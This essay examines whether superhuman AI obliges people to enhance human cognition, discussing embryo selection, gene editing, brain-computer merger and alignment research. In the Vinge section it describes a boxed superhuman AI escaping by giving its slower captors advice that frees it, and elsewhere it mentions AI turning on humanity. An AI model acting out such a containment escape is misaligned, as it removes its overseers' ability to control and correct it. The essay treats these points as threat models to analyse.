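# Does the prospect of superhuman AI create a moral obligation to enhance human cognition?

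## What is the argument that superhuman AI obliges people to enhance themselves?

Superhuman AI would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some philosophers, technologists and AI safety researchers hold that if such machines are coming, people ought to make themselves or their children cleverer, or join their minds to the machines. The idea draws on two older debates, one among bioethicists over whether healthy people may use drugs, genetic technology and devices to improve themselves, and one among computer scientists over what happens to humanity once it builds something more intelligent than itself. If enhancement is obligatory rather than merely permitted, a person who turns it down acts against a moral reason and isn't just exercising a preference.

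Cognitive enhancement means using drugs, genetic methods or devices to raise memory, reasoning or other mental abilities above a healthy person's level. Moral enhancement means making people more disposed to act well. Merger means joining human minds to AI, through brain implants or by copying a mind into a computer. The line between enhancement and treatment is blurry. The Oxford Centre for Neuroethics' *Enhancement* gives the example of two people with an IQ of 100, one of whom had an IQ of 150 before a head injury. Raising the injured person's IQ would count as treatment and raising the other person's by the same amount would count as enhancement, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally.

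Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish enhancements from useful tools. An enhancement changes how a person functions, whereas a calculator gives its user the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. This distinction matters more here because few people would object to an obligation to keep up with AI if anybody could meet it by learning to use a chatbot, but the claim that people must change themselves is controversial.

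In some fields, AI is already far ahead of people. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's toughest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. People still guide much of the work, though. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to guide or contribute to them.

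### Two goals

People who call for enhancement because of AI have one of two goals, which they often don't distinguish. Some want humans to be able to keep competing with AI, or overseeing it, as it advances. Others want governments to halt AI development and use the pause to produce people clever enough to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. The best-known advocate of the second goal is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI.

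Keeping pace with AI would take repeated rounds of enhancement as AI improved, and if the worry is about jobs or political voice, most of the population would need them. During a halt, AI would not be improving, so a small group of exceptional researchers might be enough, and they would have as long as the halt lasted. Evidence that brain implants improve more slowly than AI models therefore counts heavily against keeping pace but hardly at all against enhancement during a halt. Evidence that governments cannot enforce a halt mainly counts against enhancement during one.

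### Vinge's other road

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea an early and influential form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would soon create superhuman minds and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves, or biologists might improve the human brain.

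He did not think anyone could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned such work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also doubted that locking up a superhuman machine would work. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, the captives would surely think of advice that helped their masters but also set the captives free. He concluded that people could only influence how the change began.

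Vinge suggested intelligence amplification, which means making humans more intelligent, either biologically or with machines. He thought this would probably be much easier than building AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on what exists should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. Most of the projects he proposed were modest, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software that would let a group work better than its individual members, and network access for people away from their desks. Others were more radical. He estimated that a link into the optic nerve might carry about a megabit per second. Because a mature brain would have trouble absorbing a new high-bandwidth channel, he suggested experiments on animal embryos, with the connection in place while the brain was still forming.

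Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than AI, but he admitted that he could not show it. He was sure only that people should consider these projects and that they might give humanity more options. One of his readers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution make humans treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might well be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This is an awkward concession for an advocate of amplification, since it makes the enhanced human a possible source of the danger.

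Vinge also doubted that speed alone would make a mind much more capable. A dog's mind running very fast might never arrive at a human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of dog life, and he suspected that the strongest kind of superhuman mind would differ from a human one in the same way. If he was right, people who thought faster and forgot less could still be unable to match it.

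Vinge's essay does not claim that people have a duty to enhance themselves, and he did not even want to divert money from AI research. His guess that enhancing people would be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building AI has held up badly so far, as machines have improved much faster than people. Several of his proposals did come true, but mostly as what Erler and Müller would call tools. Billions of people now carry internet access with them, but human brains work much as they did in 1993.

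### From option to imperative

Elise Bohan, who wrote *Future Superhuman*, later went further than Vinge. MercatorNet's *Are you just an ‘ape-brained meatsack’* describes a debate between her and the columnist Mary Harrington. Bohan thinks human beings, whom she calls "ape-brained meat sacks", need technological upgrades to meet the challenges of this century. The article, which is hostile to her, links her view to the fear that AI will make people obsolete. Harrington replied that such technologies mostly turn the body into a market and benefit those who already have power.

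Zoltan Istvan, an advocate of transhumanism (the view that people should be free, or encouraged, to use technology to move beyond present human limits), made the AI argument explicitly in The Hill in 2023, in *We should embrace transhumanism; our survival could depend on it*. He wrote that AI may pass human intelligence within twenty years and that nobody is likely to stop it, so people should respond as an athlete does to a stronger rival, by getting better. He calls enhancement "not just a choice but an imperative". The comparison assumes that people could improve enough to compete with AI, whereas an athlete's rival is another human with roughly the same limits. Istvan mentions implants that might speed up learning, but he doesn't estimate how much they would help or whether that would be enough.

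Erler and Müller say the standard reason for wanting to merge with AI is that its continuing progress will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves in this way. Their example is Elon Musk's hopes for brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer by reading the brain's signals or writing to it. They report this reasoning without endorsing it, and add that the details of how the augmentation would happen remain much less clear than the motive. Sam Altman and the futurist Ray Kurzweil have also predicted some form of merger.

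In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher made a more careful case, using a conservative principle from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen that people have reason to keep a valuable thing they already have, even if they could exchange it for something better. Most people who love their dog would refuse to swap it for another, even if they were sure they would love the new one more. Danaher argued that automation threatens three things of this kind: work, which gives people mastery and social standing as well as wages; government by procedures that citizens can understand and take part in; and the sense of having achieved something oneself. Enhancement could help people keep all three. His example is a hospital that can either buy surgical robots or give its surgeons drugs that steady their hands and hold off fatigue. Patients might do better either way, but only the drugs would let the surgeons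 keep their vocation.

Danaher concluded that societies ought to give priority to developing biomedical enhancement, which is a weaker claim than that everyone ought to use it. He considered the objection that machines would improve faster than enhanced humans, and answered that a more serious threat makes the remedy more urgent. This seems too quick, because a serious threat is a reason to look for a remedy that works. If enhancement will come too late, the threat is a reason to spend the effort on something else. Danaher later wrote in *Embracing Human Obsolescence* that competing with machines through enhancement "seems unlikely to work", because the available techniques are basic and speculative and are not improving quickly. His 2016 argument also relied on the contrast between enhancement, which would raise general abilities useful at work, in politics and at home, and the threatening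 machines, each of which was good at one kind of thing. That contrast has since weakened, and Danaher himself expected it to last only until somebody built a general machine intelligence.

### Do parents owe the world a cleverer child?

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence might seem to establish an obligation to enhance. In 2001, he wrote that couples or single parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, or at least a life no worse than the others', based on the relevant information available. *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009), by Savulescu and Guy Kahane, says that couples who have decided to have a child have "a significant moral reason" to select the one who, given its genes, they can expect to enjoy the most well-being. Parents would usually do this through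 embryo selection, choosing among IVF embryos according to what their genes predict. Intelligence was one of Savulescu's main examples from the start.

The principle concerns the child's own welfare, so it favours intelligence only as far as intelligence makes the child's life go better. At present there is decent evidence that it does. In *Great minds think different*, Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) call intelligence an "all‐purpose good", at least up to a point, and cite research in which cleverer people tended to get more education and better jobs, have fewer illnesses and live longer. But those correlations come from people in economies that paid for human thinking. If machines did most of the thinking, the link with jobs could largely disappear, and the link with health might weaken too once everyone had an excellent medical adviser. The pleasures of understanding things would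 remain, but they were never the main part of the case.

On Savulescu and Kahane's account of disability, whether a condition is bad for someone depends on their circumstances, and falling short of the human norm is not bad in itself. The value of an advantage should depend on circumstances too. A talent for calculation, for example, was worth more to a clerk in 1900 than it is to someone with a spreadsheet. Anomaly and colleagues mention that extraverts tend to report greater well-being than introverts. In a world of superhuman AI, a parent following procreative beneficence might do better to select for a sociable temperament than for a few extra IQ points, though nobody knows what will make a life go well in such a world. So the principle does not by itself require parents to prepare children to compete with machines.

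A duty to have children who would rescue everyone else needs a different principle, which Douglas and Devolder (2013) supply in *Procreative Altruism*. Their principle gives parents moral reason to select a child whose existence will do more for the well-being of other people. It could favor a future alignment researcher even if the work made that person miserable. The child's well-being and other people's could plausibly conflict in this way. Anomaly and colleagues note that neuroticism combined with intelligence and conscientiousness can lead to professional achievement, but that neuroticism is also associated with fear, guilt and depression. *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* points out that both principles assume a child will be born and concern only which child it should be. Neither therefore gives people who don't want children a duty to have them.

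Savulescu does not extend these ideas to AI in his interviews, though he would be the obvious person to do so. When the interviewer in Nautilus' *The Philosopher Who Says We Should Play God* (2015) raised the possibility that AI might wipe humanity out, Savulescu answered that "we are the biggest threat to ourselves", and he said that he was not a transhumanist. He also said that the power of technology grows exponentially while people's capacity to control it does not, which could support an argument for cognitive enhancement. But he and the philosopher Ingmar Persson have used a similar idea, that technology has outgrown the moral dispositions evolution gave us, to argue for moral enhancement instead.

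Ten years later, in *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), Savulescu again did not claim that humans must keep up with AI. He worried that machines would make people's decisions for them, and said that AI could improve a person's deliberation but should not replace it. He came closest to arguing that humans must keep up when he suggested that governments might offer cognitive enhancement to people with IQs of about 70 to 85, who struggle to find work in a technologically advanced society. That argument is about inequality and does not depend on AI's recent or future progress.

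Erler and Müller describe Savulescu's earlier writing on AI with Hannah Maslen as proposing an AI system that would help people by monitoring their mental states and surroundings and warning them of bias in their moral decisions. In a 2019 article, Savulescu and Persson defended a duty to be *morally* enhanced. The argument that superhuman AI obliges people to become cleverer therefore comes from Istvan, from the technologists who favour merger and, in a qualified form, from Danaher in 2016.

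### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. Unenhanced people cannot oversee superhuman AI or hold their own against it.
2. Enhancement could close enough of the gap in time.
3. Enhancement would reduce the danger, and would do so better than the alternatives.
4. Enhancement is neither wrong nor too costly.
5. So there is an obligation to enhance.

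The step to the conclusion relies on the ordinary moral assumption that people who can prevent a great harm without unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so. Few critics would reject that assumption. They dispute the premises, all four of which must be true for the argument to work. Someone could accept, for example, that humans will be hopelessly outclassed and conclude that enhancement is pointless. The comparison in premise 3 is also hard to establish, because the alternatives include not building superhuman AI and using other AI systems to oversee it.

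The premises change with the goal. For those who want a halt, premise 1 becomes the claim that unenhanced people cannot solve alignment, and "in time" in premise 2 means before the halt breaks down. In Danaher's version, the harm to avoid is the loss of things people value, so premise 3 could hold even if AI threatened no one's life.

The strength of the obligation also depends on who has it. It looks weak for a single adult, because one person's better memory makes almost no difference to whether humanity can control AI, and somebody who takes a drug to keep a job is acting out of prudence rather than duty. Parents might have an obligation under procreative altruism, but the child would bear the risks and would need decades to grow up and become able to help. States are the most plausible candidates because they can pay for research, test whether enhancements are safe and decide who gets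 them. Danaher's conclusion about priorities already reads like advice to those who allocate funding. A state's obligation to develop enhancements would not automatically oblige its citizens to use them.

The obligation would probably be pro tanto, meaning a real moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. Savulescu and Kahane's "significant moral reason" is of this kind. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, charged that Savulescu "confuses reasons with obligations". Those who defend enhancement as a response to AI might answer that even a pro tanto obligation becomes very strong when survival is at stake. But the same stakes also strengthen the case for every other measure that might reduce the danger, and some of those would compete with enhancement for money and time.

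## Could enhanced or merged humans keep pace with AI?

Whether enhancement could close enough of the gap in time depends on how much a method improves a person's abilities and how long it then takes for the improvement to become useful. Embryo selection for intelligence is the easiest method to quantify because companies already sell it.

### Choosing among embryos

Each embryo inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so embryos from the same couple differ. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each one and add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants into a predicted IQ. If the parents use the embryo with the highest prediction, their expected gain over choosing at random is

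$$\text{expected gain} = E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)] \times \sigma$$

The first term is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The second term, σ, is the standard deviation of predicted scores among sibling embryos.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation (σ) of 7.5 points. Choosing the better of two embryos would then add about 4 points on average, and choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5. The assumption is generous because it requires a predictor that captures half of all variation in IQ, and nobody has one that good. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and so a variance of 225. About half of the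 genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings, so such a predictor would give a variance among embryos of 225 × ½ × ½, or about 56, which is a standard deviation of 7.5.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, builds on Shulman and Bostrom's paper but estimates smaller gains. The common variants that standard genetic tests read explain about a third of the variation in IQ scores, so by its estimate, selecting the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 points. With the best predictor of 2016, the gain was about 3 points, or less than 1 after allowing for embryos lost during IVF. A 2019 study in *Cell*, reported by Mother Jones (2026), calculated an average gain of 2.5 points from screening five embryos, which implies that predicted IQ varied among the embryos with a standard deviation of only about 2.15 points.

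A predictor's accuracy can also be overstated. Educated parents tend to pass on both their genes and a home environment that favors education, so a score built from the general population will partly reflect the home environment. Sibling embryos would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score is useless for choosing between them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* therefore bases its estimate of the gain on the score's accuracy within families.

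In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* described a much larger number, from a technical document that the startup Nucleus Genomics published in September. With ten embryos, the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. But parents who skip the test would on average get an average embryo, so the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is about 7.2 points. Nucleus says its model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive scores within families, which gives a σ of about 4.6. With that value, the formula reproduces the company's figures almost exactly.

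| Estimate | σ among siblings | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 7.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Cell study, 2019 | 2.15 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

If Nucleus is right, prediction has improved a good deal since 2019. Its figure is for a couple with ten embryos, any of which could become a healthy baby, and many couples have fewer. The figure also holds only if a model tested on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, all now well into middle age or older, works equally well for children born in the late 2020s, which nobody has yet checked by following such children.

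The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body in the United States, found that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Jonathan Anomaly, who co-authored the paper that called intelligence an all-purpose good and now works for Herasight, another embryo selection company, told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's predicted IQ score on its own is "borderline nonsense".

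A gain of 7.2 IQ points would still matter if a whole population had it. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise more than fourfold. A country might well want that, but those people would be about as clever as the cleverest people alive today, whom AI already outdoes in parts of mathematics.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, choosing the best of a hundred embryos would add about 19 IQ points, less than twice the gain from choosing the best of ten. Iterated embryo selection would get around this limit. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos, and repeat, implanting only the last generation. Each round might take months, whereas a human generation takes twenty years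 or more. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add nearly 58 points if every round worked as well as the first, but later rounds would add less because selection gradually uses up genetic variation. The laboratory would also need several unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the people who paid for the child would be related to it more as distant ancestors than as parents.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes. Scientists have bred mice from such eggs but have not yet done the same in humans. Researchers also build the predictors from data on ordinary people, so nobody knows whether the scores would still be accurate for a child whose predicted IQ was higher than anyone's has ever been.

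Germline editing changes an embryo's genes directly, so parents aren't limited to the variants they carry. In June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, on early human embryos. The team targeted the PCSK9 gene, which affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which control fetal haemoglobin, Elizabeth Nolan Brown wrote in Reason. When Egli's group tried ordinary CRISPR editing in 2020, some embryos lost long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome. The new method avoided that damage, but many embryos were mosaics, with the change in only some of their cells. Egli said the technique would not reach clinics soon.

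Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported that the geneticist Alexis Komor called the work by Egli's team a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". It is still a long way from raising intelligence, because the team changed two sites in the genome, whereas thousands of variants affect intelligence, most of them by a small fraction of an IQ point. Researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants has the effect, so some edits would do nothing. Anomaly says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

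Editing embryos to make babies is also illegal in most of the places that could do it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. China prohibits it too, though rules it issued in 2025 may allow some work on human reproductive cells. Startups are preparing anyway. Preventive began in 2025 with $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and says it only wants to prevent disease. Cathy Tie's Origin Genomics aims to show that editing disease genes in embryos is worth the risk (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Bootstrap Bio, whose founders openly wanted to raise intelligence, has closed for lack of money.

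The delay is a worse problem for keeping pace. If a couple choose an embryo in December 2026, their child will be born in the autumn of 2027, and even a prodigy would not start research until about age twenty, in 2047. By then the child's enhancement will be twenty years out of date, and embryo selection cannot be repeated on an adult. AI developers, by contrast, release better models several times a year.

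Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now campaigns for embryo editing, thinks there may be time. According to Mother Jones, he sees about a 20% chance that an artificial general intelligence will have decided by 2050 that humans are in its way. He may partly be hoping that such an AI would not turn on people. But if he is counting on slow progress, the estimate looks out of date after a year in which AI settled many famous open problems.

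Editing adult brains would avoid the wait. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the Institute's reading list for would-be researchers and funders, includes a 2023 essay by Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, the founders of Bootstrap Bio, who argued that adults might use CRISPR to make themselves much more intelligent. A clinic would have to get editing molecules past the blood-brain barrier and into billions of neurons, then make many changes in each without provoking an immune reaction. Even then, many of the relevant genes may act while the brain is forming, in which case changing them in an adult would have little effect. The reading list presents the idea as a possibility and lists no trials.

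### Joining the brain to a machine

Merger is more promising because the machine half could improve as fast as AI does. Ray Kurzweil, who has the most specific forecast, expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to the cloud during the 2030s. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence many times over. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Its technology is a long way from the cloud connection he expects in the 2030s. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that Subsense was still experimenting on mice and showed visitors a cap that did not work.

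Elon Musk's case for his company Neuralink is about bandwidth. People take in a great deal through their eyes but send information out slowly, by speaking or moving their thumbs. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Musk estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. He argues that this would be unbearably slow for a superhuman AI, and that a fast brain-computer link would help people keep up with it and communicate what they want.

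Altman gives a different reason for merging. He feared that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, and hoped that merger would put everyone on one team. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", he wrote that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out what a successful merger looks like. He thought merger could take milder forms, such as a close friendship with a chatbot. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that "the full-on-crazy version" would be uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes both statements and treats the plan as a threat to humanity's existence. Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. The company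 hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound rather than electrodes.

So far the devices do much less than any of these hopes require. Oreskovic wrote in September 2026 that Neuralink had put implants into roughly a dozen people, all paralysed patients who can now control a computer by thinking. In 2024, Neuralink reported that its first patient had reached 8 bits per second in a cursor test, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. The implant therefore gave a paralysed man nearly the cursor control that a healthy person has with a mouse. No company has shown that an implant makes a healthy person remember or reason better. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, discuss such enhancement as a future possibility.

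Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people would gain little from brain implants. Surgery risks infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the benefit from a computer outside the skull, which is also easier to upgrade. The eye already delivers millions of bits per second to a large part of the brain that evolved to interpret them. Sending the brain more data would not help unless the rest of it could make sense of the data faster. People also could not simply download each other's knowledge, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

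The Institute's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers "No". Like Bostrom, the Institute says that screens already get information from the internet into the brain. Loading a skill directly would mean fitting it into a person's existing thoughts and beliefs, and nobody knows how the brain encodes those. If scientists began to find out, AI developers might use the partly understood results before biologists could finish their work. The Institute compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but the cars would come first. The Institute still wants people to enhance themselves, for use during a halt to AI.

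The horse analogy is useful for timing, but Amdahl's law, a rule engineers use for parallel computers, explains why merger should fail even with excellent hardware. If a tenth of the work in a merged mind has to pass through the biological brain, the whole could never go more than ten times as fast as the brain alone, even if the machine did everything else instantly. An AI with no human part doesn't have this limit. A merged person could go faster by giving the brain less to do, but the human part would then contribute less to the result.

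Typing with thumbs may not be what slows people down. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister estimated that people act at about 10 bits per second, in activities from typing to competitive video games, although their senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. If the limit is how quickly people think, a faster connection to a computer will not remove it. Musk could reply that people lose most of their rich thoughts when they put them into words, and that an implant could capture the thoughts before then. That might be true, but no device has done it.

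Defenders have a better reply, that people don't need to match AI's speed. A company's director works far more slowly than all the staff together and still decides what the company does. Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, worries that people are trying to steer AI through keyboards and screens. He wants a brain-computer link to carry human intentions and values into the machine and give AI systems something to learn from directly. On this view, people would keep pace in the sense that matters if AI went on doing what they wanted. A fast link could help if the main difficulty were communicating what they wanted. But directors also have to judge what their staff tell them, and if someone can't follow a superhuman AI's reasoning, receiving it faster won't help them judge it. Human-computer chess teams, one of Vinge's modest proposals, beat computers playing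 alone for some years, until the programs became so good that the human partner had little to add.

### Would the merged person survive?

The remaining option is to replace the slow part, the brain. If chips took over its work piece by piece, or a computer ran a copy of the whole mind, the bottleneck would disappear. The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that the person might not survive the change. She wrote a 2019 Financial Times article headlined "Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind".

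Susan Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) gives two reasons, one of which concerns consciousness. Nobody knows whether a silicon chip can support experience, as neurons do. If it can't, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would gradually stop feeling anything. The resulting system might still behave as before and insist that all was well, so friends couldn't easily tell. Schneider suggests testing chips in one small part of the brain at a time and asking people whether any of their experience has gone missing.

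The other reason concerns personal identity. Kurzweil thinks that a person is a pattern, which could continue in a different material. Schneider asks what happens if a machine scans a brain without harming it and then runs a copy on a computer. The original person is still alive, and the copy has the same memories and character. They can't be the same individual, since one could die while the other lived. The natural conclusion is that the copy is somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying the original would change that.

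Gradual replacement avoids creating a duplicate, but Schneider points out that merger is also supposed to make people vastly more intelligent, which would change the pattern itself. Anyone who thinks that a person is a pattern must then say how much change the person could survive, and matching superhuman AI would require extremely large changes. Schneider advises humility about whether a person would survive merger, because the philosophical theories disagree and a mistake could not be undone.

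Some philosophers think that psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character, is enough for a person to survive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted that two copies could not both be identical to the original and concluded that identity is not what matters. He thought that having a future person continuous with me in the right way is about as good as ordinary survival, even if there are two such people. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that gradual uploading would probably preserve both the person and consciousness. He imagined replacing one percent of a brain each month with circuits that did the same job. He thought it would be odd for experience to vanish in a particular month, or to fade slowly while the person sincerely kept describing it as vivid.

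These replies are reasonably persuasive about a copy that works just like the original. They help less with merger as a way to keep up with AI, because Chalmers' circuits do what the neurons did and so leave the person no cleverer. A defender could propose adding improvements slowly afterwards, and point out that a toddler survives growing into an adult who has a far more powerful mind and has forgotten nearly everything the toddler thought. Parfit's view is only partly reassuring, since he held that the psychological ties that matter can weaken over time, and a superhuman mind might have very few left to the person who began the process.

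Torres reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. If Schneider is right, Altman will lose very little, because he would be dying anyway, but a healthy thirty-year-old who replaced their brain to keep up with AI could lose fifty years of life.

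## Would smarter humans make AI safer, or is something else needed?

Even if a halt gave enhancement enough time to work, there would be an obligation to enhance people only if smarter people would make the world safer, and do so more effectively than the alternatives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to enhance researchers during a halt, thinks they might, because it believes people could in principle solve alignment but are nowhere near smart enough now.

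The Institute gives its reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its main worry is that researchers can't tell when they have found a solution. Alchemists were often sure they could turn lead into gold, but they were wrong. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but the first serious mistake with superhuman AI could kill everyone. The Institute holds up Einstein as a model because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. It hopes that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would.

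Einstein is a mixed example, though. He spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one, so the talent that led him to general relativity did not reliably help him recognize when he was on the wrong track. The Institute needs people who are better at both coming up with ideas and judging them. A method that aims to raise IQ scores might improve people's ability to come up with ideas much more than their ability to judge them.

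AI could perhaps do the work instead. The Institute replies that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check a plan for making a superhuman mind safe.

The Institute trusts enhanced humans more than AI because they would have nearly the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and because the cleverest people alive seem to have the same basic social motives as the rest of us. They would only need to be clever enough to design an AI deliberately, which wouldn't require superhuman intelligence, whereas companies now grow AI systems through training and don't understand the result. The Institute still wants candidates who are visibly altruistic before they are enhanced,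 a slow enhancement process and an institution with good incentives, and it accepts that people may reasonably fear a power grab. Those conditions matter a great deal, because people with ordinary human brains have seized power before.

This plan cannot work during an AI race. The Institute imagines many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and says they could not beat the AI companies to superhuman AI if the race had six years left. It also says that the plan is very uncertain to succeed and that people who dislike enhancement can still support a halt. For the Institute, then, any duty to enhance human cognition comes after a duty to stop the race.

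### Would cleverer people build the danger faster?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the mathematician who campaigns for embryo editing, told Mother Jones that his years at the Institute had convinced him he was not smart enough to solve alignment. In November 2025 he defended human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, on his blog tsvibt. "X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI kills everyone.

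Benson-Tilsen says he partly defers to Yudkowsky, but he also gives his own arguments. The first uses the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose bias in favour of the status quo. He thinks that making people less clever would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He admits that this isn't really a proof.

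Benson-Tilsen's answer to the first question is doubtful. If people had always been much less clever, nobody could have built dangerous AI. His argument is stronger for small changes made today, when the chips and the basic methods already exist. Slightly less clever researchers might still build superhuman AI and be worse at making it safe. But the present level of intelligence could also be safer than a higher one, because laws, professional norms and schools have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden crop of geniuses might escape their influence. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection himself in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects arguments against his own position, including many he rejects.

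He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. An AI that causes havoc is much easier to make than one that benefits people, just as anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build any powerful AI, safe or not, can also learn from failed attempts, while those trying to build a safe one may get only one try and have to do the thinking beforehand. Extra intelligence should therefore help the second group more.

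The argument that smarter humans would make AI safer holds only if building superhuman AI no longer requires difficult ideas. If companies can get there by spending more on computers, additional geniuses won't bring it much closer. But if it still requires conceptual breakthroughs, those geniuses may well make them.

Benson-Tilsen also expects abundance to weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of geniuses were curing cancer and making wonderful films, people would have less reason to risk building AI to get the same things. This is probably his weakest argument. Companies want AI partly because they expect it to be cheaper and faster than even brilliant employees, and a government that fears a rival's AI would still fear it if its own hospitals improved.

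An obvious objection is that many of the cleverest people alive already build AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that even cleverer people would see the danger sooner, just as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He also argues that if most of the clearly most capable people said AI must not be built, others would find it harder to carry on. Finally, he says that if society steers its best minds into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. This last reply is too broad, because it would make any harm clever people did a reason to have more of them.

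The sequel makes the objection more precise. Research on making AI more powerful offers plenty of experiments, and many people can work on it in parallel. Alignment has fewer useful experiments, and a newcomer must first learn why the known approaches fail. Alignment may therefore benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people, while work on more powerful AI also benefits from a larger number who are merely very good. If so, the few IQ points that embryo selection companies now offer would mainly help make AI more powerful, and only far larger gains, which nobody can yet produce, would help alignment much. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, since restricting it would be unfair and probably impractical. Enhanced children would grow up free to take the best-paid job, which might be at an AI company.

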